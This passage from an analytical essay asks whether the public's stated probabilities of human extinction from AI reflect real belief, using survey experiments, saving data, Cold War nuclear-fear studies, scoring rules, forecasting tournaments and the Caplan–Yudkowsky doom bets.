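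People also have reasons for restricting AI that have nothing to do with extinction. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) found that support for strict oversight in Germany and Spain was associated with expecting AI to displace jobs, with age, and with attitudes to risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people, who were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones.

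The correlation can also be misleadingly low. Someone who is confident that governments will control AI may give extinction a low probability for that reason, yet strongly support the controls. Most polls ask only how likely extinction is, so people's answers already reflect what they expect governments to do. The Harvard question avoids this problem by asking for the risk if nobody interferes with the companies.

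### Holding worry and trust fixed

Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust. The full test would also hold worry fixed, but they had no separate measure of it.

Suppose the correlation with support for a pause is 0.3 for people's estimates and 0.5 for their worry, and the correlation between estimates and worry is 0.5. With everything measured in standard deviations, the effect of the estimate with worry held fixed is

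(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.07

People's estimates seemed to matter a fair amount for which policies they support, but they hardly matter once worry is taken into account. Errors in people's answers may explain part of this drop. If random error makes up half of the variation in the estimates and none of the variation in worry, the effect of the underlying estimate is about 0.14. Researchers would therefore need to know how reliable both answers are before comparing them.

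A more basic difficulty is that belief may affect support through fear. If Ruth's belief frightens her, and her fear leads her to support a pause, her belief is the reason for her support. Yet among people who are equally frightened, estimates might not predict support at all. So if the association disappears when equally frightened people are compared, that is only weak evidence against the belief reading, though an association that remains is good evidence for it.

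### Does support rise step by step?

If the number matters, we might expect support for restrictions to rise from people who say 1% to those who say 5% and 20%, although someone who believes in even a small chance of extinction can reasonably support strict policies. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises a *Nature* editorial for dismissing talk of an AI doomsday, states in its title the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

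Suppose a policy would cost Ruth £10 and remove a tenth of the risk. To keep things simple, she counts only her own life, which she values at £1 million. If she thinks the chance of dying in an extinction is *p*, the policy is worth

*p* × 0.1 × £1,000,000 = £100,000 × *p*

to her. At 20% it is worth £20,000, and at 1% it is worth £1,000. It is worth its price as long as *p* is above 1 in 10,000. We should therefore expect nearly everyone who gives 1% or more to support a cheap policy, and support to be almost flat from there upwards. A flat line wouldn't mean that people don't believe their numbers.

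The size of a person's estimate matters more when the policy is expensive. If it cost £5,000, Ruth should support it at 20% but not at 1%, because the break-even point would be 5%. Survey questions about AI rarely mention a price, so some people may support a policy only because it seems free. Pollsters could present the policy to each respondent with a randomly chosen drawback, such as higher prices or a delay to new medicines. If people believe their estimates, support should fall first among those who give low ones as the drawbacks get larger.

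Researchers could also compare policies with different purposes. Public funding for AI safety research would reduce the risk without punishing anyone. A special tax on AI companies' advertising revenue would punish the companies but do little to prevent extinction. People reporting a belief should support the research more than the tax, while people complaining about the companies should support the tax at least as much as the research.

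Ruth and Martin could agree about the risk and still disagree about a law, because support also depends on whether people think the policy will work and whether they think existing rules already do enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of attitudes to EU rules, found that people's judgments of whether current policy was adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements.

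### Moving the number with information

If people's estimates affect the policies they support, information that changes the estimates should also change support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about existential risk is unlikely to build a public movement that demands action on AI. But several studies have given people news about extinction from AI and asked for both their estimates and their views on policy.

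Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 American and Dutch people read an article or watched a video. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise, so people weren't just agreeing more with everything.

For its next study, in April 2023, the organisation asked Americans about a six-month pause on training the most advanced models. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who thought AI laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't rose from 22% to 35%. According to the organisation's *AI X-risk in the News*, the mean estimate of extinction risk also rose, by 4 to 11 points depending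 on the item.

The differences between the items are more interesting than the averages. The table covers the five items for which the posts give all three changes. The last column is about how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a pause, whichever way they would vote.

| What people saw | Mean probability of extinction | Concern (0 to 10) | Likelihood of voting (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
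| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| CNN interview | +9 points | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| CNBC interview | +9 points | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Fox News video | about +8 points | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Fox News article | about +4 points | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The Fox News video raised the mean probability almost as much as the two interviews did, but it had a much smaller effect on concern and interest in voting. In one Fox News group, the share who wanted laboratories to pause fell. This suggests that people's willingness to act follows their concern more closely than their probability estimate. But only 50 people saw each item, there was no control group, and a few very large increases may account for much of the rise in the Fox News mean.

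In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports a stronger experiment, run for a master's degree at Oxford. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

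The frightening article raised people's assessments of existential risk the most, and the hopeful one raised them the least. But the hopeful group showed the highest support for a federal agency for AI. All three groups supported the agency more than the control group did, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. Support for a six-month pause was highest among those who had read the frightening article.

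The result for regulation may fit the belief reading, even though the people who saw the least risk supported regulation at least as much as the others. Readers of the hopeful article also tended to think regulation would be more effective, and in Ruth's calculation, a policy that removes a fifth of a 10% risk is worth as much as one that removes a tenth of a 20% risk. The result for the pause fits either reading, because the frightening article raised both fear and estimates of risk. Johanna found that fear helped to explain support for a pause, but she measured it after people had read the article, when their beliefs might also have changed. She asks readers to treat the results with caution. Each emotion was represented by only one article, so something else about the articles could have made the difference.

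### If the number collapsed and the support did not

Researchers could run a more powerful experiment by randomly assigning people to give their estimates either as percentages or as "1 in X", then asking everyone about the same policies. In the 2022 survey of college graduates, switching from percentages to "1 in X" lowered the median estimated chance of AI-caused extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a far larger change than any news article is likely to produce.

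The fall in estimates is too large to explain steady support by saying that even small chances of extinction matter. Ruth's £10 policy is worth £2,000 to her if she puts the chance at 2%, but only about a third of a penny if she puts it at 1 in 30 million. She might still support it if she cared enough about the people who would never be born, but few respondents are likely to reason like that. So if the typical estimate fell by a factor of several hundred thousand and support stayed the same, people's support did not depend on their estimates.

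Something else would have to explain people's support for AI policies, and that could still be a belief, such as the vague thought that extinction is unlikely but possible. Researchers could check whether the people who gave the highest estimates in each format were also the most supportive. If they were, the estimates would reflect some real difference between people, though it might be a difference in worry rather than belief. If neither format's estimates were related to support, it would be hard to see what they had to do with policy.

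The choice of policy would matter a great deal, because someone who wants to regulate AI to protect jobs has no reason to change her mind when her estimate of extinction falls. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that people who know about the extinction risk often support a government-mandated pause, but so do some people who don't know about it. It also says that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. The experiment should therefore use a policy that makes little sense except to prevent extinction, such as an international agreement not to build AI that could escape human control.

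Support might also fall in the "1 in X" group because people who have just written "1 in 30 million" want to seem consistent, and so don't support a treaty. Asking half of each group about the policy before asking for their estimate would show how much of the difference came from this. No one appears to have published such an experiment, for extinction from AI or from any other cause.

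## Do people who give high numbers live as if they believed them?

Ruth gives up nothing by supporting a treaty in a survey, but she has to live with the consequences of her private choices. If she thinks the world may well end soon, she has less reason to save for old age or wait for any other distant reward, and perhaps more reason to try to prevent the disaster. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a challenge that people who warn about AI often face: "if you think we're doomed, why are you saving for your retirement?" The strength of this challenge depends on how soon they expect the end, as well as how likely they think it is.

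### What a sincere believer would change

In 2023 the median American answer was a 15% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over those 77 years, that is about 0.2% a year, whereas a 15% chance within ten years is about 1.6% a year. In the American survey that asked people in late middle age about living to 75, about 0.8% of respondents died each year. Someone of that age who believes in a 15% chance by 2100 should therefore think their yearly risk of death is roughly a quarter higher than it would otherwise be. If they believe in a 15% chance within ten years, they should think it is about three times as high.

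To see what this does to saving, suppose Ruth has £100 to divide between now and retirement, and that spending 10% more is worth the same to her at either time, however much she is already spending. If she is sure of reaching retirement, she saves half. If she thinks the chance of reaching it is *s*, the best amount to save, in pounds, is

100 × *s* / (1 + *s*)

Ruth is ten years from retirement. Her daughter, who is 30, has 35 years to go. The table ignores ordinary causes of death and assumes that the yearly risk of extinction stays the same.

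| | No risk | 15% by 2100 | 15% within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk | 0 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Ruth saves | £50 | £49 | £46 |
| Her daughter saves | £50 | £48 | £36 |

A 15% chance of extinction by 2100 would lead Ruth to save only £1 less, which no survey could detect. Her daughter would cut her saving by more than a quarter (last column), which should be visible in a large sample, although errors in people's answers would weaken the link between those answers and behaviour, as they do for ordinary investors.

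Even her daughter would go on saving, though. Someone who sees only an even chance of reaching retirement should still put away £33, and only someone certain of doom should save nothing. A pension is a sensible hedge because an old age in poverty is much worse than having some money left over when the world ends. *AI practical advice for the worried*, a post for people who fear an AI catastrophe, mentions ways life could stay fairly normal, such as AI progress stalling or regulation keeping AI out of much of the economy.

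### Saving under the bomb

During the Cold War, many Americans gave high probabilities of disaster within much shorter periods. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the share was 29%. An even chance over ten years is a risk of 6.7% a year. If people who gave that answer believed it and expected to die in the war, they should have saved about a third less, even for a retirement only ten years away.

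The 52% includes everyone who answered exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant "don't know", as some of the teenagers did. In 1983, when Gallup asked about nuclear war in words rather than percentages, roughly half of Americans called it fairly or very unlikely.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that a greater threat shortens the period people plan for, which makes them less willing to put off spending. He looked for this effect in national figures by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of American saving since the Second World War. A later article, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), compares countries and reports that evidence from national trends and from individuals also suggests that fear of nuclear war reduces saving.

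Americans fitted the pattern well. According to a research grant summary on the website Grantome, they had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialised world. But their taxes, pensions and access to credit also differed from those in Germany or Japan, and there are too few industrialised countries to separate these influences on saving.

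Trends within one country are hard to interpret too. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* reports that Americans' fear of war rose with threats, troop movements and crises between the big powers. Such events can also change prices, taxes and military spending, any of which might affect saving. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, found that expecting nuclear war had a significant negative effect on saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993. The 1980s seem not to fit this pattern. Fear of a world war fell by nearly half between 1983 and 1989, yet American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983.

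Comparing individuals at the same moment avoids many of these problems. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who expressed more fear about the likelihood of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. Their saving had also worsened, and they planned to save less relative to what they already had. The relationship remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

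This result counts against the nonattitude reading, at least for nuclear war, because people who had picked a number arbitrarily would have no reason to save less. It is less helpful for separating belief from attitude, because "fear about the likelihood" of war could be a probability or a feeling, and a frightened person might spend money for comfort without calculating anything. Other studies have linked anxiety about nuclear war to low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of social support, which may be associated with low saving for other reasons. The psychological controls should account for some of this, but probably not all. The result also doesn't strictly concern extinction, since someone who expects to survive a war that destroys the banks also has little reason to save.

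### Why most people did nothing

Little private behaviour other than saving seemed to change. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons was 77%. But Fiske wrote that "Most people do nothing," and few wrote to their representatives, gave money to campaigns or even signed a petition.

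She compares them to a friend with cancer, who had reason to think she had a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend understood the diagnosis, but she believed she couldn't change the odds, seldom worried, and got on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial, but hardly anyone would conclude that she thought her doctors were wrong.

Fiske describes two small groups that did act. Antinuclear activists campaigned because they thought citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one. Survivalists thought people could survive a nuclear war but not prevent one, so they built shelters and stored food. Ordinary people did nothing because they didn't expect anything to work.

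The survivalists are a problem for the attitude reading, as is anyone who gives a high number without being worried. They rated nuclear war as relatively probable and put effort into preparing for it, but didn't report worrying about it. But the evidence on them is thin, and one study got a different result for how high their estimates were.

Activists' opinions and feelings were only somewhat stronger than other people's. They stood out more for thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and for believing that people like them could influence governments. Two studies found that activists also thought war was more likely than other people did, but another study did not. So helplessness explains inaction better than disbelief does, although campaigning may also make people feel more effective.

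People's behaviour can change even when their probability stays the same. In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. For a few weeks the film made people think about nuclear war more than usual, and some rang an antinuclear phone line or contacted campaign groups, mainly for information. But Fiske reports that it had essentially no effect on how likely they thought nuclear war was.

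Most people also do very little about any political issue beyond voting. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske warned psychologists against insisting that nuclear war should be different from other issues, and against assuming that everyone shared their concern. The same warning applies to AI researchers who wonder why people who tell a pollster there is a 20% chance of human extinction don't join a protest.

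### Pensions and parties

No one appears to have published a survey that links the public's estimates of extinction from AI to saving, careers or plans for children. Most of the evidence is testimony from people who follow the subject closely. In the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one contributor was still saving for retirement but spending more freely, throwing more parties, changing careers to work on AI, and giving only to charities that reduce existential risk. This is close to the behavior the saving formula implies, with some activism added. But people who answer such a question are likely to be those with something to report, and many of them have skills that make a change of career look worthwhile, whereas Ruth, a school secretary, has fewer options.

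One contributor to the same discussion argued that a Roth account, a type of American retirement account, is better than an ordinary taxable account even for someone who is certain the world will end by 2030. This is because savers pay in money that has already been taxed and can withdraw those contributions at any time. A researcher who took having a retirement account as a sign of not expecting doom would wrongly class such a person as a sceptic.

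People may also stop saving because they are hopeful. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will create such abundance that in a decade or two nobody will need to save for retirement, which Schrager (2026) disputes in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. Someone who believes Musk has as much reason to spend now as someone who expects to be dead by then. Others may save more because they expect transformative AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that households may want to be wealthy when it arrives. A change in saving is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also ask people what kind of future they expect.

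### What interest rates can show

If enough people expected catastrophe and saved less, borrowers would have to offer them more to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to look for beliefs about AI in financial markets. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*

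Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in what people consume, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Expecting extinction raises *h* and expecting an AI boom raises *g*, so either expectation should raise interest rates.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were expecting it much too late.

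Their argument works much better for detecting an expectation of imminent extinction than for detecting the sort of probability ordinary people give. If every investor in the world believed in a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, *h* would be 0.2%, and interest rates would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary rate changes caused by news about inflation or government borrowing could easily hide that rise. A 15% chance within ten years would add about 1.6 points, which would be much harder to miss.

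Economists also dispute the other half of the theory, that expecting faster growth raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing, so expecting it need not have one simple effect on borrowing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. If that is possible, expecting an AI boom could cancel out the effect of expecting extinction on interest rates, and low rates would not rule out either expectation.

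Interest rates reflect the expectations of people and institutions with a lot of money to invest. Ruth and millions of people with savings like hers could be sincere about their estimates without affecting the bond market.

### Which inaction counts

Habit can also keep people from acting on a belief. Many people chose their pension contributions when they started a job and haven't looked at them since, so their saving reflects what they expected years ago, if they expected anything. Like the Vanguard investors, they may have formed a new belief since then and not acted on it.

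Not campaigning against extinction is only weak evidence that a person doesn't believe the high number they gave, unless they think campaigning works. Suppose Ruth could lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion by giving £1,000 to a research group. If she values her own life at £1 million and counts nothing else, that reduction is worth a tenth of a penny to her. If she counts all eight billion people alive, her gift saves eight lives on average, which is very cheap at £125 each. So she could believe her number and still not give if she is mostly thinking of herself and her family. Her inaction would be harder to explain if she gave generously to save strangers' lives, agreed that the research would help, and still never considered funding it.

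Inaction is the strongest evidence of disbelief when acting would benefit someone whatever anyone else does. Ruth's daughter can decide how much to spend this year without influencing a government. If she says there is an even chance that everyone will be dead in ten years, but happily locks extra money away until she is 65 with no tax break or employer's contribution, she probably doesn't believe her number. If she says 15% by 2100, the same saving isn't evidence for or against her believing it.

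A survey could remove the influence of habit by offering people a new choice of this kind. Suppose someone who sees no risk of extinction is indifferent between £100 in one year and £200 in 20 years. If she instead believed the risk was 1.6% a year, the later payment would have to be about £272 for her to remain indifferent. At 0.2% a year, it would have to be only about £208.

Researchers would also need to ask each person about shorter delays, because some people are simply impatient. They would need to ask whether people trusted them to pay in 20 years, and whether people expected to be rich by then. If people who gave high probabilities of extinction in the near future still asked for no more money to wait than equally patient people who gave low ones, that would be much better evidence that they didn't believe their answers than their having pensions.

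## Why can extinction forecasts not be scored, and can bets replace the score?

Researchers can score forecasts of ordinary events by waiting to see what happens and paying the most to those who came closest. They usually use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually hold. These formulas don't work for extinction, because nobody will be left to collect if it happens.

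### Why honesty normally pays

The best-known formula is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule. In a version worth up to £100, someone who reports a probability *r* receives

- £100 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) if the event happens
- £100 × (1 − *r*²) if it doesn't

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that the river in her town will flood this year. If she reports 20%, she will get £36 after a flood and £96 otherwise, so she expects 0.2 × £36 + 0.8 × £96, or £84. If she reports 50%, she gets £75 either way. If she reports zero, she gets nothing after a flood and £100 otherwise, which is worth £80 to her on average. In general, someone whose degree of belief is *p* expects

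£100 × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from her own uncertainty and does not depend on her report, *r*. The penalty for misreporting is (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

The argument assumes that Ruth cares only about her average earnings. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who are neutral about risk. Someone who hates gambling might report 50% because they prefer a certain £75 to an uncertain £84.

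The Brier rule also gives people little reason to be careful about very small probabilities. If Ruth thinks the chance of a flood is 1% but reports zero, she expects to lose only a penny. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore prefer a logarithmic rule for very unlikely events. It scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so anyone who reports zero for an event that then occurs gets a score of minus infinity.

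### What extinction does to the formula

If the question is about human extinction, Ruth can collect only if it doesn't happen. The first line of the payment formula is worth nothing to her, and her expected earnings become

£100 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*²)

Her belief still affects how much she expects to earn, but no longer affects which report earns the most. Since 1 − *r*² is highest when *r* is zero, she should report zero whatever she believes. If she thinks the chance of extinction is 20%, she expects £76.80 from reporting 20% and £80 from reporting zero. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% expects £1.90 from reporting 90% and £10 from reporting zero. The logarithmic rule fails in the same way, because its infinite penalty for reporting zero applies only if humanity goes extinct, and then nobody can pay it.

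Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay her for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so she maximizes her expected pay by saying zero, even if she has seen accounts that suggest bankruptcy is likely.

Uncertainty about payment does not by itself discourage honest answers. If researchers score one answer in ten, chosen at random, honesty still earns the most on average, because the expected payments for both outcomes fall by the same proportion. Extinction, however, cancels only the payments that would have rewarded a high forecast.

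Suppose a pollster promised respondents' families a payment in 2100 for accurate forecasts of extinction. The average answer should fall even if every unpaid answer had been honest, because the families could collect only if humanity survived. A pollster who ignored this could wrongly conclude that people had been exaggerating, like the partisans who gave less partisan answers when researchers paid them to be correct.

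### How little survival proves

Suppose Ruth's neighbour puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at practically zero, while Martin puts it at 15%. If humanity survives, the neighbour will have given that outcome a probability of nearly 1, and Martin 0.85. The evidence will then favour the neighbour by only 1 to 0.85, so an observer who began undecided between them would end up just 54% confident that the neighbour was the better forecaster.

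Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had put the chance at 90%, favouring the neighbour over that forecaster by ten to one. So waiting can discredit confident forecasts of extinction fairly well, but it provides little evidence against the median American answer of 15%.

With ordinary events, researchers get round this by asking many questions and combining the weak evidence from each. To do the same with extinction, and favour the neighbour over Martin by 20 to 1, they would need about 19 planets like ours, all of which survived. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, point out that it may take centuries to discover who judges extreme risks well, and that even then we'll have seen only one run of history. Nobody will ever know, for example, how lucky we have been to avoid a third world war.

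### Scoring the warning signs

Forecasters can instead predict nearer events that would signal danger. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing several such indicators, each closely linked to the long-run risk but only loosely to the others, so that they don't all measure the same thing.

They also propose arranging indicators in a "conditional tree", in which forecasters estimate how each event would change the chances of later ones. In their invented example, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The table gives the other numbers. "Fast growth" means that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045, and "catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070.

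| Result by 2030 | Chance of fast growth | Chance of catastrophe with fast growth | Chance of catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the programming test | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| AI does not pass | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If AI passes, the chance of catastrophe is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8%, or 13.4%. If it doesn't, the chance is 1.4%. Someone who accepts these numbers should start at 7.4%, halfway between the two, and move to 13.4% or 1.4% in 2030, depending on the result. Learning whether the Red Sox had won the World Series should not change the estimate.

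A good indicator has to be both informative and reasonably likely to occur. According to Karger and colleagues, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make nuclear extinction seem far more likely, but they put the chance of such an attack at less than 1 in 100,000. A small naval skirmish in the South China Sea has a 1% to 10% chance, but would barely change anyone's estimate of extinction. Forecasters must use judgment to choose events between these extremes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how quickly the link between early signs and distant outcomes fades.

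The statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that claims to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock and his co-authors reply that the tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. The American intelligence agencies that sponsored the original tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Better forecasts of such events could still help governments notice the early signs of a catastrophe.

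In their reply, however, Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though they say neither side knows where the methods stop being worthwhile. One reason is that it takes more events to tell which forecaster is right when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster says 40% for every event on a list, another says 60%, and the first is right. After about 37 independent events, the evidence should typically favour her by 20 to 1. If they say 0.1% and 1% instead, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 330 events in a row that don't happen.

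But Tetlock and colleagues argue that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. If any frightening story about the distant future were enough to stop a technology, whoever told the worst story could block anything from genetically modified crops to particle accelerators. To reject the sillier stories, someone has to judge how likely they are.

### What the first results showed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has produced enough results for an early test of its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. These questions deal with subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons.

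The experts, who had given higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters, forecast AI progress more accurately. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

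Forecasters who did well on the resolved questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk than other forecasters, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term skill may still matter, because 38 questions on such varied subjects measure it only roughly. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

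Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. This is a good reason not to use their extinction estimates as guides to the real risk, but it is only weak evidence about whether they believed those estimates.

Even a perfect record on indicators would not test the most important part of the forecast, which is how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe. People who agree about the pace of AI can still disagree completely about that. Events by 2045 could show that a forecaster was right about powerful AI and explosive growth, but not whether she was right to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in that case instead of 2%.

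If the two sides choose the indicators together, neither can easily dismiss a result it dislikes as irrelevant. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected to change their minds the most.

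Indicators could also reveal whether an ordinary respondent has a belief, even if they can't show that it is accurate. A pollster could ask Ruth for her estimate if AI passes some test by next summer, and for her estimate if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should lie between the two. Next summer the pollster could interview her again without reminding her of her answers. If she had said 30% for a pass and 10% otherwise, and AI had passed, a new answer of about 30% would suggest that her number expresses a belief. Fear could also raise her number, but there is no reason to expect it to raise it to the figure she gave a year earlier.

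### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction has the same flaw as a scoring rule, because someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around this, which *Betting on bad futures* explains with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice expects the world to end in a year. Bob pays her today, so she can spend the money before then. If the world still exists in a year, she pays him back a larger sum.

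In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the danger fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody properly controls ends the world before 1 January 2030.

Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, however badly things have gone for them. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world, or if an asteroid kills everyone, but he couldn't collect in either case. Caplan remarks that he would therefore have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. So if the bet reveals anything about Yudkowsky's beliefs, it is how likely he thinks it is that nobody will be left to collect, whether or not AI is responsible.

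To find the lowest probability at which such a bet makes sense, suppose the believer receives an amount *A* now and must repay *B* after *n* years if the world survives. If he were sure of surviving, an amount *A* today would be worth as much to him as *A* × (1 + *i*)^*n* later, where *i* is the real interest rate. He expects to make the repayment with a probability of 1 − *p*. He should therefore accept if

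*A* × (1 + *i*)^*n* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *B*

or, rearranged, if

*p* ≥ 1 − *A* × (1 + *i*)^*n* / *B*

At 2% interest, $100 grows to about $129 over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030. The break-even probability is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. If Yudkowsky was betting for the money, he must have thought the chance of extinction by 2030 was higher than that.

Caplan's side of the bet has the same break-even point. He should accept if his probability is anywhere below 35%, so his willingness to bet is weak evidence that he finds the danger far-fetched.

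In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who also expects an AI catastrophe. He paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The table shows how the break-even probability depends on the interest rate, with the length of the later bet rounded up to four years.

| Real interest rate | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
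|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

The 2017 figure depends heavily on the interest rate because the money has so long to grow. At 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years without any bet, so Caplan called the arrangement primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The later bet is more informative because few investments reliably double in four years.

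### Why a bet may not reveal a belief

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's first post how the bet differed from any other loan. If the world ends, nobody will have to repay a mortgage either. This is a serious problem for the 35% figure. Suppose a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 2% above inflation. He could borrow about $155 in 2017 and owe $200 in 2030. That is $55 more than Caplan gave him for the same repayment, so the bank loan would have been a better deal even if he were certain of doom.

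We can therefore use the break-even formula to infer a person's belief only if he can't borrow on better terms. Many people can't, especially for 13 years and without security. But someone who is short of cash may accept an expensive loan whatever he thinks about AI.

The lender also has to trust the borrower. One of Caplan's readers thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet in 2030 and settle it. If Yudkowsky had expected a 20% chance of never having to pay even if the world survived, his break-even probability would have fallen from 35% to 19%. Caplan could have demanded that he put $200 in a locked account, but then Yudkowsky would have had less to spend before the end than without the bet. A believer benefits from being paid first only if he can spend the money, but if he spends everything, he may be unable to repay the lender.

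People may also bet for the publicity. Sumner thought the arrangement made sense if its purpose was to put two prominent people on record. The money was trivial for both of them, and an argument about AI that reaches thousands of readers could easily be worth $100 to someone who wants to warn people.

Yudkowsky said he made the bet to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet that the world would survive. Caplan had won every bet he had made, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against a computer program winning a match at the board game Go and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet with Caplan did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. Because the bet began partly as a joke, the 35% probability implied by its terms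 may not have been his forecast.

When Caplan announced the 2026 bet, he wrote that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks sincere believers obviously would. This argument has some force against people who are nearly certain that the end will come before 2030, but much less against someone who thinks the chance is one in two. That person still has reason to avoid ruinous debts and keep a pension, because they may well live past 2030.

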